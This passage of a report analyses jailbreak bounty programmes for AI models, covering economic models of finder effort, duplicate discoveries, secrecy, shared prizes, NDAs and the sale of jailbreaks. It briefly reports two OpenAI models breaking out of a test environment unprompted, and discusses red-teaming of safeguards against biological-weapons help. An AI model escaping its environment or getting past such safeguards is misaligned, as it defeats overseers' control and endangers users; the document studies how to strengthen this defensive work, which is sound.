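Each person therefore puts in more effort when the reward is larger and less when more people are competing. An example with invented numbers has four finders, six attackers, *K* = 0.5, *c* = 2, recognition worth 5, an attacker's gain of 30, and a loss of 75 to the company if an attacker is first. With these numbers, Gal-Or and colleagues' formula for the most profitable bounty gives 20.

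| | No bounty | Bounty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each finder's effort | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Each attacker's effort | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a finder is first, if there is a flaw | 23% | 37% |
| Company's expected loss to attackers | 28.75 | 23.75 |
| Expected bounty payments | 0 | 3.67 |
| Total expected cost | 28.75 | 27.42 |

The bounty saves the company at least as much as it costs, even though an attacker still finds the flaw first most of the time. It can also bring savings that the table leaves out, because finders who join the programme agree not to publish before a fix.

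In the model, the best bounty rises with the damage a breach would do and with what attackers can earn. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of recognition the company gives. A company running a private programme should invite fewer expert finders than it expects attackers. The formula gives about five finders for ten attackers, and about 50 for 100. Beyond that point, each extra finder discourages the others so much that the company loses more than it gains. The model also predicts that a company with a bounty programme will release its software earlier. Gal-Or and colleagues don't expect this to hold for every real company, since it depends on checking reports and installing fixes quickly.

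According to a footnote in the paper, finders discount a reward by the risk that the company will mistakenly downgrade a severe finding. A $50,000 reward with a 30% chance of wrongful rejection motivates people about as much as a guaranteed $35,000. Developers that don't publish their rubric for grading jailbreaks may therefore get less effort from finders for the same reward.

Other parts of the model fit jailbreaks less well. In the model, the race ends once an attacker exploits the flaw, because an attack usually alerts the company, which then repairs the software. But a developer may not notice when someone gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot, and other attackers can then keep using the same technique. The race also continues after an honest finder wins if the AI system has many other jailbreaks. The model gives good reason to think that better pay makes finders work harder,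 but it is much less informative about whether paying for one jailbreak keeps attackers out.

### When taking part costs something

Software bounty programmes now receive many poor reports written with AI. Bugcrowd said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. In January 2026 the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports. Other programmes have made reporting harder. GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first payment, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam.

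Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, examine whether such rules help the companies that pay the bounties. They add two assumptions to Gal-Or's model. First, taking part requires each finder to give up some time, money or privacy, so finders join only if the expected profit makes up for it. Second, the company pays to process reports, and the number of reports rises with the finders' total effort. Attackers never use the platform, so the rules don't burden them. Oyama and colleagues also use a version of the race in which people respond to how hard their rivals are working, whereas in the simpler version above, attackers work equally hard whatever the bounty.

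In the main example, there are ten attackers, and stricter rules raise the cost of taking part by about a third. The number of expert finders falls from about 26 to 9. Those who remain work 17% harder, but total search effort drops by 60% and attackers win more often. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total costs rise by 9%. If reports are expensive enough to process, the company saves more on them than it loses to attackers. For companies with more to lose from a breach, reports must be more expensive to process before the rules save money.

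That result assumes the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty doesn't gain from stricter rules, because it could have reduced the number of finders more cheaply by lowering the bounty.

AI-generated spam prompted the paper, but its model includes no worthless reports. It therefore includes the harm from driving away good finders but not the rules' main benefit, keeping out bad reports. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a filter aimed at worthless reports would be better than a general barrier, provided it rarely rejected good ones. The security company GitGuardian gives an example of how hard that is. When it reported leaked private keys, the people checking the reports demanded proof that would have required attacking a system.

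A platform might not notice that its rules were doing harm. In the example, each remaining finder's chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the average finder appears to be doing better. Oyama and colleagues estimate that a company would need to observe at least 13 reports to detect the fall in valid reports, but at least 112 breaches to detect the rise in successful attacks.

Finders also have to apply and sign NDAs to join the biology programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, while attackers face no such requirements. Anthropic partly makes up for this by giving participants free access to its model. However, reports to its programme are expensive to process because a specialist has to judge whether each answer about biology is correct. Judging whether the barriers are worthwhile would require figures for how many good finders they deter.

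### What finders did in software bounty programmes

Finders in software bounty programmes may spend weeks on a flaw and earn nothing because someone else reported it first. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that put duplicates at 30–40% of submissions. If a valid report has a 35% chance of being a duplicate, a $10,000 bounty is worth an average of $6,500 to a finder before any other risk. Duplicates also increase when more people take part. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of one platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many new finders joined and valid duplicates rose disproportionately.

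Finders also respond by going where there is less competition. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Most had a burst of discoveries within weeks of opening, and then the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ *t*⁰·⁴, where *t* is the time since launch. A programme that followed this curve exactly and received 100 valid reports in its first week would get about 40 in its tenth and 21 in its fiftieth. Programmes varied, and Twitter's received reports at a nearly constant rate.

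Rewards per discovery rose as a programme aged, but an individual finder's chance of making another discovery fell faster, so it made sense to move to a new programme. Each additional programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Older programmes lost fewer reports than newer ones, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose the most. In one version of the analysis, each new opening was associated with about 2.3 fewer reports that month for a programme that had just started and about one fewer for a year-old programme.

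Maillart and colleagues also found that programmes with twice as many finders had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. They attribute this to differences in skill and outlook, since each person notices a few flaws that others miss and then runs out of ideas. They therefore recommend bringing in new people. Gal-Or and colleagues advise keeping a private programme small, but they consider interchangeable finders who all chase the same flaw, so extra finders mostly hinder one another. Maillart's finders were searching products with many flaws. A larger group therefore makes more sense for a model with hundreds of jailbreaks. The case for a small group is stronger for a well-protected model with only one or two, but only if the developer already knows whom to invite, because the person it needs may be a newcomer with an unusual idea.

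The race can also lower the quality of reports. O'Hare and Shepherd (2020), in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, describe finders who leave out essential details in their hurry to submit. While the company asks for the missing information, a second finder may send a complete report. Under a first-come rule, the second report is a duplicate, so the second finder may get nothing despite having done the more useful work.

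This is likely to be worse for jailbreaks. Their success depends partly on chance, so it takes time to measure how often one works, on how many questions and on which models. A careful finder could lose the prize by taking that time. Barton-Cooper, who wasn't racing anyone for a bounty, needed about three days to confirm that his jailbreak worked on several companies' models.

### How often two people find the same flaw

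When a finder reports a flaw privately, the main danger is that an attacker discovers it too. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from software, and the estimates differ widely.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of these repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report, so somebody else reported at least 6% of all the Chrome flaws and 13% of all the Android flaws within a month.

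Repeat discoveries are hard to count. The first version of the paper, published three months earlier, gave rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers. Many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. Herr and colleagues then checked the records by hand and counted only cases involving two different parties.

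RAND, a policy research institute, found a much lower figure in the same year. Its researchers, Ablon and Bogart, studied a private collection of previously unknown flaws and the code to exploit them. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws within a year and under 1% within 90 days. Over the collection's 14-year life (The Intercept, 2017), the share was 40%. A flaw stayed useful for 6.9 years on average. The researchers warned in a 2017 Black Hat talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the choice of time period can change the percentage significantly.

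Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to software makers, often in heavily tested products with bounties, while RAND studied flaws that a skilled group had chosen to keep. Someone planning a 90-day embargo would conclude from RAND's figures that the risk was negligible, and from the Android figures that it was serious.

Finders most want to know whether an attacker already has the same flaw, but neither study measured this directly. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept that RAND counted only discoveries that became public. A criminal or a foreign government that found the same flaw would normally keep quiet, so the true rate could be higher. The rates in *Taking Stock* have a similar gap because attackers don't report flaws to Google. A leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency gave a rare look at a secret collection. Only one of the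 five serious flaws in the leak had already turned up in somebody else's attacks, but Herr and colleagues caution against relying on this 20% because nobody knows how much of the agency's collection leaked.

Attackers and honest finders may also be looking for different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of Chrome and Firefox which found that the flaws attackers exploited differed systematically from those bounty hunters reported. If so, the two groups are only partly competing to find the same flaws, and a bounty protects users less than Gal-Or's model implies.

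### The rush after a model's release

People competing for credit for a jailbreak can start as soon as a new model is released. For example, claims to have bypassed GPT-OSS's safeguards and Fable 5's system prompt appeared within about a day of each release. Both models are famous, so these cases don't show how long a claim usually takes.

The time until the first public claim is a poor measure of a model's safeguards. People don't post their failures, and a little-known model may go unbroken for a month because nobody has tried. People can also claim a jailbreak after only partial success. In Anthropic's public demonstration, a participant with one harmful answer could have posted a screenshot days before anybody got answers to all eight questions. The hours experts spend in paid tests are a better measure because they include time spent by people who found nothing.

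Techniques that worked on an older model may work on a new one, and a finder can try them in minutes on release day. Someone who wants public credit therefore has a reason to save a good technique for the next big release, because reporting it earlier lets the developer train the next model's classifiers to block it. Outsiders don't know how many finders hold techniques back, but the incentive is stronger when the developer offers neither money nor recognition for an early report.

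Maillart and colleagues found that finders crowd into new bounty programmes, and they recommend drawing finders to major software updates in the same way, perhaps with temporarily higher rewards. An AI developer could similarly open a bounty for a new model shortly before its public release, so that people eager to be first would have a private place to send what they found. This wouldn't attract someone who mainly wants an audience, unless the developer also promised to credit them publicly.

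### What changes when AI does the searching

AI is making it cheaper to look for flaws. Sistany argues that finding exploitable flaws in real software no longer takes scarce expertise. He cites Anthropic's report that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when told to. He also cites a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw, although nobody had told them to attack anything. Few people had access to these models, so the results show that such attacks were possible, but not what they would cost an ordinary attacker. Sistany accepts Adam Chlipala's argument that most software used to be safe mainly because the few people able to break it had better uses for their time.

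Systematic search also works on some language models, as FAR.AI showed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But FAR.AI's more expensive searches of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found no universal jailbreak.

The reward formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of cheaper searches. With a $25,000 prize and a 10% chance of success for each finder, cutting the cost of a search from $1,000 to $100 raises the number of participants from 22 to about 250. If everyone finishes searching before the developer announces a winner, the developer can expect to check about 25 valid reports instead of two, but it still pays for only one. The finders' total spending stays about the same. These estimates assume that the searches are independent. If 250 people run the same AI tool with the same instructions, they may do little better than one person.

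Gal-Or and colleagues point out that if AI reduces search costs equally for finders and attackers, the race between them simply speeds up. If it helps attackers more, the company has to raise its bounty to keep pace. People still have to check what the AI produces, which is difficult in biology for both finders and attackers.

### Why the software figures don't carry over

It is not safe to assume that 30–40% of jailbreak reports are duplicates, or that attackers independently discover about 13% of jailbreaks. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, for example, nobody found a universal jailbreak, so nobody lost the top reward to a faster finder.

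The duplicate rate depends heavily on how many different jailbreaks a model has. Suppose 50 people search, each with a 10% chance of success, and each successful search finds one of the model's jailbreaks at random. The developer pays $25,000 for each different jailbreak.

| Different jailbreaks in the model | Share of valid reports that are duplicates | Expected reward for each searcher |
|---|---|---|
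| 1 | 80% | $497 |
| 10 | 21% | $1,975 |
| 100 | 2% | $2,440 |

Some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others, which would raise the share of duplicate reports. Even so, a strongly protected model with one remaining weakness could have a far higher duplicate rate than a poorly protected model with a hundred.

Duplicate jailbreaks are also harder to identify than duplicate software bugs, which engineers can often trace to the same piece of code. Two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, while two that look alike may get past different safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Pliny independently developed similar jailbreaks, but whether that counts as one discovery or two depends on how broadly the grader defines a technique. Developers have a financial reason to define techniques broadly, because they then pay for fewer reports.

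Annual rediscovery rates are also less informative for hosted models. The flaws RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average, while a developer can change a chatbot's classifiers at any time and may replace the model within months. A count from one developer's records would also miss people who found the same technique on a competitor's model.

How a finder discovered a jailbreak is probably a better guide to the risk that someone else will find it than any average for software flaws. A finder who combined a few public techniques should assume that attackers can do the same within days, especially with AI to help. One who spent months on an original approach has more reason to think nobody else knows it, but can't be sure. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years before two separate teams found it within days of each other.

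## How secrecy and exclusive rewards affect finders' effort

A developer can choose how to pay the people who look for jailbreaks in its model, what to tell them about one another's results, and what they may say afterwards. These choices affect how many people search and how soon they give up. People often group these choices together as "secrecy" or "exclusivity", but a developer can adopt one rule without the others.

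### Four separate rules

Suppose again that a bookshop owner offers customers a prize for getting the alarm code out of the shop's chatbot. The owner could pay only the first customer who succeeds. The owner could also keep a success quiet so that other customers go on trying, or forbid the winner to publish the method or to warn the café next door, which uses the same chatbot. Payment and secrecy are separate choices, so the owner could pay only the first winner but display that person's name in the window, or pay everyone who succeeds and require them all to keep quiet.

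| Rule | How it could raise effort | How it could lower effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding that somebody has succeeded | Finders don't learn that everyone else has failed, so they are slower to give up | Finders may suspect that the prize has already gone |
| Barring finders from publishing | The developer can more safely give finders test questions and special access | Finders lose public credit, and some refuse to sign |
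| Paying only the first finder | Finders hurry | Finders who expect to be slower stay away |
| Barring reports to other developers | A developer may pay more for a report its competitors don't get | Finders lose other rewards, and their work protects fewer people |

The biology programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI bar finders from publishing and give them no clear right to tell other developers. This could reduce what a finder earns from a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 and OpenAI pays $50,000, so a finder in both programmes could in principle earn $85,000. One who may report to only one company can earn at most $50,000, or 41% less.

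Developers that warn each other about jailbreaks can also reduce a finder's income. If Anthropic passed a jailbreak to OpenAI, OpenAI might fix it before the finder could submit it there for a reward. But sharing would make users safer, so it would be better to pay the finder from a joint fund, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, than to stop the companies from sharing.

### Paying one finder or all of them

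Suppose ten people search for a jailbreak, each with a 10% chance of success, and the prize is $25,000. The developer could give the whole prize to the first finder, divide it equally among everyone who succeeds by a deadline, or pay each successful finder the full amount. The formula for expected rewards in the previous section gives these results:

| Payment rule | Each searcher's chance of a payment | Average payment to those who get one | Expected reward for each searcher | Developer's expected cost |
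|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finder takes all | 6.5% | $25,000 | $1,628 | $16,283 |
| Equal shares | 10% | $16,283 | $1,628 | $16,283 |
| Everyone in full | 10% | $25,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Paying every successful searcher in full looks more generous only because the developer spends more. If the developer cut the payment to about $16,300 per success, each searcher could expect $1,628 under all three rules. Exclusivity by itself therefore makes no difference to people who care only about their average earnings. If exclusivity changes how hard people search, the reason must be their attitude to risk, when they are paid, or what they learn about other people's results.

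A finder who lives on bounties would probably prefer a 10% chance of about $16,300 to a 6.5% chance of $25,000. A hobbyist with a salary may not have a preference.

Paying only the first finder encourages people to hurry, which helps if the jailbreak is dangerous, but it also produces the incomplete reports described earlier. If all finders share the reward equally, a finder can spend another week measuring how often the technique works without losing money, but has no financial reason to report it before the last day of the contest. A developer could reduce the delay by setting short deadlines.

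Equal shares are also easier to abuse. If two people succeed and one submits the jailbreak again under a friend's name, that person and the friend together collect two thirds of the prize instead of half. A private programme can limit this by checking participants' identities, but this would be hard in an open one.

### When hiding a success keeps people searching

Finders usually don't know whether a model has a universal jailbreak left to find. Each failed attempt makes one seem less likely, and hearing that everyone else has failed is even more discouraging. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) analyses contests in which people learn this way. The organiser benefits from only one success and decides how to divide a fixed prize and what to tell the contestants.

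Suppose two customers are trying to get the bookshop's alarm code from its chatbot. There is an 80% chance that the owner gave the chatbot the code. If so, each attempt has a 75% chance of getting it. An attempt takes $6 worth of the customer's time, the prize is $40, and each customer can try once in the morning and once in the afternoon.

First, suppose the owner announces the morning's results and pays only the first customer to succeed, splitting the prize if both succeed at the same time. Both customers try in the morning. If both fail, the chance that the chatbot knows the code drops from 80% to 20%. A customer who succeeded in the afternoon would receive $25 on average, because the other might succeed too. The afternoon attempt is therefore worth:

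**0.2 × 0.75 × $25 = $3.75**

That is less than $6, so both give up.

Now suppose the owner hides the morning's results and shares the prize equally among everyone who succeeds by the end of the day. A customer who failed in the morning thinks there is a 37.5% chance that the other one succeeded. In that case the chatbot certainly knows the code, and a second success earns half the prize. There is a 62.5% chance that the other customer failed too, which makes another attempt worth $3.75 as before. On average, it is worth:

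**0.375 × 0.75 × $20 + 0.625 × $3.75 = $7.97**

This is more than $6, so the customer tries again. The extra attempt helps the owner only if both customers failed in the morning, and if they had known that, they would have given up.

The chance that somebody gets the code rises from 75% to about 80%, while the average number of attempts rises by 40%, from 2 to 2.8. The owner may still be pleased, since the customers do the extra work. Halac and colleagues show that the extra effort can be worthwhile even for an organiser who weighs the contestants' effort against the benefit, provided a success is worth much more than the prize the organiser can afford. This condition plausibly holds for a universal jailbreak that helps with biological weapons.

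The owner must both hide the results and share the prize. If the owner hides the results but pays only the first customer to succeed, an afternoon attempt can win only if the other customer failed in the morning, so its value falls to $2.34. If the owner shares the prize but announces the results, two morning failures discourage the customers as much as before. If one customer succeeds in the morning, the other tries again for half the prize, even though the owner already knows that the chatbot leaks the code.

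Halac and colleagues extend this to any number of contestants, who can stop at any time. Let *λ* be the rate at which a person succeeds if there is something to find, *c* the cost of searching per unit of time, *w* the prize, and *N* the number of contestants. They compare contests in which an earlier finder never receives less than a later one, and reach these conclusions:

- If *λw* ÷ 2 is less than *c*, the organiser should announce the first success at once and give that person the whole prize.
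- If *λw* ÷ *N* is more than *c*, the organiser should hide all results until the end and share the prize equally.
- Otherwise, the organiser should share the prize and stay silent until a certain number of people have succeeded. That number is the largest *n* for which *λw* ÷ *n* is at least *c*.

A rough application can treat one search as the unit of time. If the prize is $25,000, a search costs $1,000, and each search has a 10% chance of success if a jailbreak exists, the expected reward is $1,250 for a half share and $833 for a third. The developer should therefore announce the results once two people have succeeded. If AI tools cut the cost of a search to $200, even a tenth of the prize would justify searching, since the expected reward would be $250, so with ten contestants the developer should hide the results until the end. Cheaper searches strengthen the case for hiding results,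 as long as the developer also shares the prize.

Hiding results also helps more when contestants doubt from the start that there is anything to find, as finders may well do with a strongly protected model. But each search of such a model is also less likely to succeed, which favours announcing results immediately. A developer would need to estimate both the finders' initial doubt and each search's chance of success to know which rule suited its model.

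In this theory, when the organiser announces results and pays only the first finder, adding contestants doesn't change the chance of success. A larger group learns sooner that its searches have failed, and everyone gives up after the group has done the same total amount of searching. More participants did raise the chance of success in the previous section's formula, but that formula assumed that everyone completed a full search regardless of what happened to the others.

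OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest paid only the first finder in full. If OpenAI didn't promptly tell participants when somebody had won, it combined hidden results with a winner-takes-all prize. In this theory, that combination is never better than announcing the winner. OpenAI could avoid it by telling participants only that the prize had been won, which would reveal nothing about the technique.

Contestants may keep a success hidden even without an NDA. A successful contestant wants the others to stop searching, because fewer winners means a larger share of the prize. Announcing the success would prove to the others that there is something to find, and when even an *N*th of the prize is worth pursuing, they would search harder. A contestant who cares only about money therefore keeps quiet. One who wants public credit may announce the success anyway, but the theory leaves out that motive.

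Several other assumptions fit jailbreaks imperfectly. A developer often wants to know about many different jailbreaks, and Halac and colleagues note that an organiser who wants a success from every contestant may do best by sharing the prize and announcing results. Hiding results also has no benefit if contestants use unrelated approaches, because one person's failure is then no evidence about another's chances. And a developer that fixes a reported jailbreak straight away may reveal that someone has succeeded, since anyone using a similar technique will notice it has stopped working. The developer could run the contest on a separate, unchanged copy while it fixed the public model, but curious participants would compare the two.

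### A test with poker chips

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the theory on 56 people, mostly students, at the University of Alaska Anchorage. Participants could draw a poker chip from a bag or take $6 instead. A green chip won the $40 prize, or a share of it. Participants knew there was a 20% chance that the bag contained no green chips. They made choices under every combination of hidden or announced results and a shared or winner-takes-all prize, with different proportions of green chips.

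When 75% of the chips in a good bag were green, the numbers were the same as in the bookshop example. In agreement with the theory, people who had failed were about 60 percentage points more likely to draw again when results were hidden and the prize was shared than when everyone knew that both players had failed and the first winner took the whole prize.

The theory only partly explains why. Hiding results raised the figure by about 43 points even when the first winner took everything, although in theory nobody should have drawn again under that rule. Sharing the prize added another 16 points. The theory also predicted that announcing results and paying only the first winner would work better when a quarter of the chips were green, but Deck and Kimbrough found no significant difference. As expected, people often tried to copy a rival's success when results were public and the prize was shared.

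The experiment supports hiding results more strongly than the theory does, but many participants who drew again under the hidden winner-takes-all rule made a choice that loses money on average. A developer might get extra effort from this mistake in one contest, then lose its best finders once they worked out what their time had earned. Drawing a chip takes seconds and no skill, while finding a jailbreak can take weeks. Participants also saw the contests in a fixed order, beginning with hidden results and a shared prize, though they could go back and change their answers.

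### What a higher reward buys

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty programme. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive systems stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses company records to compare the bugs Google received before the change with those it received in the following six months.

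They calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means the number of bugs and the average reward rise by the same percentage.

| Type of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Rise in average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 |
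| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 |

Google's monthly spending rose nearly fourfold, from roughly $53,000 to $202,000, while the number of bugs rose 37%. Much of the extra money presumably went to people who would have reported the same bugs anyway. The extra spending therefore makes sense mainly if the best new reports were very valuable.

Bugs found in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month, from about 1% of the total to about 7%. The estimated elasticity was 7.2, but the 95% interval ran from 2.2 to 32.4 because there were so few bugs. Google can be fairly confident that these bugs increased more than in proportion to the reward, but it can't be sure how much more.

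The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Established finders also turned to more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that finders are either professionals who go where the pay is best or people who come across a bug while using a product and report it for a modest payment. Hardly any of the productive newcomers came from Google's other programmes, but some may have left other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

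Two Google programmes that didn't raise their rewards had no significant increase in bugs, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the increase. There was also a statistically significant jump in bugs in the most sensitive systems when rewards rose, but not in bugs overall. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out other causes.

OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak in July 2026. This would bring in about 21% more valid reports if the elasticity is 0.21, and more than twice as many if it is 1.34. The higher figure may be more accurate here, because professionals pursue difficult, well-paid findings like universal jailbreaks. But the number of jailbreaks that exist limits how many can be reported, and OpenAI chooses who may take part. Google's increase in reports might have been smaller if the productive newcomers in its programme had needed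 an invitation.

### Planting something to find

Finders may also choose not to search because a long search could earn them nothing. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose that organisations plant a bug in the system and pay whoever finds it. The planted bug has no value to the organisation, but it gives people a better chance of earning something, so more of them search and some may find real bugs.

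Suppose finders believe there is a 20% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, and each search has a 10% chance of finding it if it exists. A search costs $1,000, and the developer has $25,000 for rewards. Even a finder with no competitors could expect to earn only 0.2 × 0.1 × $25,000 = $500 from a search, which is less than the search costs, so nobody searches.

Now suppose the developer moves $5,000 of the prize to a planted weakness that each searcher has a 50% chance of finding. A lone searcher can expect $2,900, and seven people join before the expected reward falls to about the cost of a search. If there is a real jailbreak, together they have a 52% chance of finding it. The developer pays about $7,050 on average, which is worthwhile if learning about a real jailbreak is worth more than about $68,000.

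For about the same money, the developer could have hired seven people to search, but the planted weakness shows whether they searched properly. If nobody finds it when half of them should have, the developer should not be much reassured by the absence of other reports.

Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted bug is enough, because spending the money on the easiest bug to find is always most efficient. In their model, planting a bug helps most when real bugs are likely and valuable, or when the budget is too small to attract people by itself. Their argument is mathematical, and they had no data from a programme that had planted bugs.

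The main difficulty is that the model treats a search as all or nothing, so anyone who looks for the planted bug also looks for the real ones. An actual finder could collect the easy reward and stop. The developer could make the planted bug harder to find, but fewer people would then look for it.

Planting a real weakness in a public model would also endanger users. A developer could instead give participants a test version with weaker safeguards on a harmless code word than on dangerous biology. The code word would have to be vulnerable to the same kinds of techniques as the biology information, or the contest would reward people for learning the wrong skill.

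### What finders lose by keeping quiet

A ban on publishing takes away the chance to earn a reputation, which many finders want. This could greatly reduce participation, because a developer usually pays only one winner, whereas several people can earn a reputation from the same contest.

In the previous section's example, a search costs $1,000, the first finder gets $25,000, and 22 people take part. If publishing a success is worth another $5,000 in reputation or job offers, and each person has a 10% chance of success, the right to publish adds $500 to each person's expected reward and participation rises to 49. Without that right, the developer would have to double the prize to attract as many people. This assumes that all the successful finders, about five people, get full credit. If only the first gets any, participation rises only to 28.

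Finders don't need to publish immediately to get most of this benefit. An NDA that let them outline their work after a fix would preserve much of the credit, though less for someone whose reputation depends on being first in public. But an NDA may also make searching easier, because Anthropic might be less willing to give free access and its test questions to people who could publish the questions.

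The evidence that NDAs keep jailbreak finders away is anecdotal. Apart from the forum comments mentioned earlier, it is mainly a suggestion by Barton-Cooper and Gleave that capable people "may already be opting out", and both are testers with an interest in better terms. Some jailbreakers who publish on X would do so whatever the contract terms.

The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says that many people already look for safety failures and post them on Twitter (now X) for their own entertainment. A private bounty may then change who receives their findings without making them search more. In a 2023 report, the think tank Rethink Priorities listed this among the main drawbacks of AI safety bounties, because a company that insists on privacy would be paying people who were exploring its models anyway not to publish striking examples of danger. The think tank recommended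 publishing every submission that was safe to publish and offering leaderboards and other non-monetary rewards.

Public credit and small prizes can attract many people without producing useful findings. Rethink Priorities describes a 2022 contest in which OpenAI asked for examples of harmful or faulty answers from ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries for 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for its models, so the prizes averaged less than $7 an entry. One researcher thought OpenAI had learned nothing important from the entries, but blamed this mainly on the contest's design and suggested asking each entrant for several examples of one problem.

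Uncertainty about what a developer will accept may deter people as much as an NDA does. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* found that OpenAI's public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks, had rewarded six vulnerabilities. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The essay says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also considers that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was rejecting reports to save money. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't explain what it accepts. The essay suggests publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the amounts paid. Developers could remove the dangerous details first, and this would probably cost them less than raising the reward.

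### Selling a jailbreak instead

Anthropic has warned that a finder who gets a poor offer from a developer might sell the jailbreak to criminals. ZeroFox reported that Claude jailbreaks were for sale on Telegram, which suggests that there are buyers, or at least that sellers hope to find them, but doesn't show that the sellers would have accepted a bounty.

People who find software flaws are already tempted to sell them to brokers instead of reporting them. Wang and colleagues write that brokers tend to offer far more than bug bounties do, sometimes by orders of magnitude, though only for a narrow range of flaws. Yet Google received more valuable reports after raising its top reward to about $100,000, which was probably still well below what brokers would pay for the most sought-after exploits. Many finders evidently don't sell to the highest bidder. Some have moral objections or fear prosecution,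 and others have found flaws that brokers don't want.

A developer can therefore get more reports without matching criminals' prices, as long as it pays enough to make honest work worthwhile for people who would rather report. A higher reward is less likely to change the behaviour of someone with no scruples, who can sell a jailbreak first and claim the bounty afterwards. Even that late report helps the developer, because it can then fix the jailbreak and make the criminals' purchase worthless.

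### How a developer could measure the effect

Neither Barton-Cooper and Gleave nor *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* measures how many people NDAs deter, how long the remaining finders search, or how many jailbreaks are sold to illicit buyers. Google's data are the best evidence here on how finders respond to pay, but they concern software bugs.

Anthropic's tests allow a crude comparison of effort in invited and open contests. The 183 active participants in its invitation-only bounty in 2024 spent an average of at least 16 hours each. In its public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 11 hours each. The two tests also differed in length, in the questions and in the system under attack, so the comparison can't show how secrecy affected effort.

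A developer could test how secrecy affects effort by randomly offering half of its invited finders the usual NDA and the other half one that lets them publish an outline after a fix. It would compare how many people in each group signed, how many hours they worked and what they found. Anthropic invited 405 people in 2024. A trial of that size would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference if 60% signed the strict version and 75% signed the looser one.

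It would be much harder to tell whether the looser terms increased the number of universal jailbreaks found, because so few are found in well-protected models. The trial would also miss people whom the NDA had deterred from applying. To include them, the developer could advertise different terms in successive rounds and compare the applicants, though changes in the model or the reward between rounds would make the results less certain.
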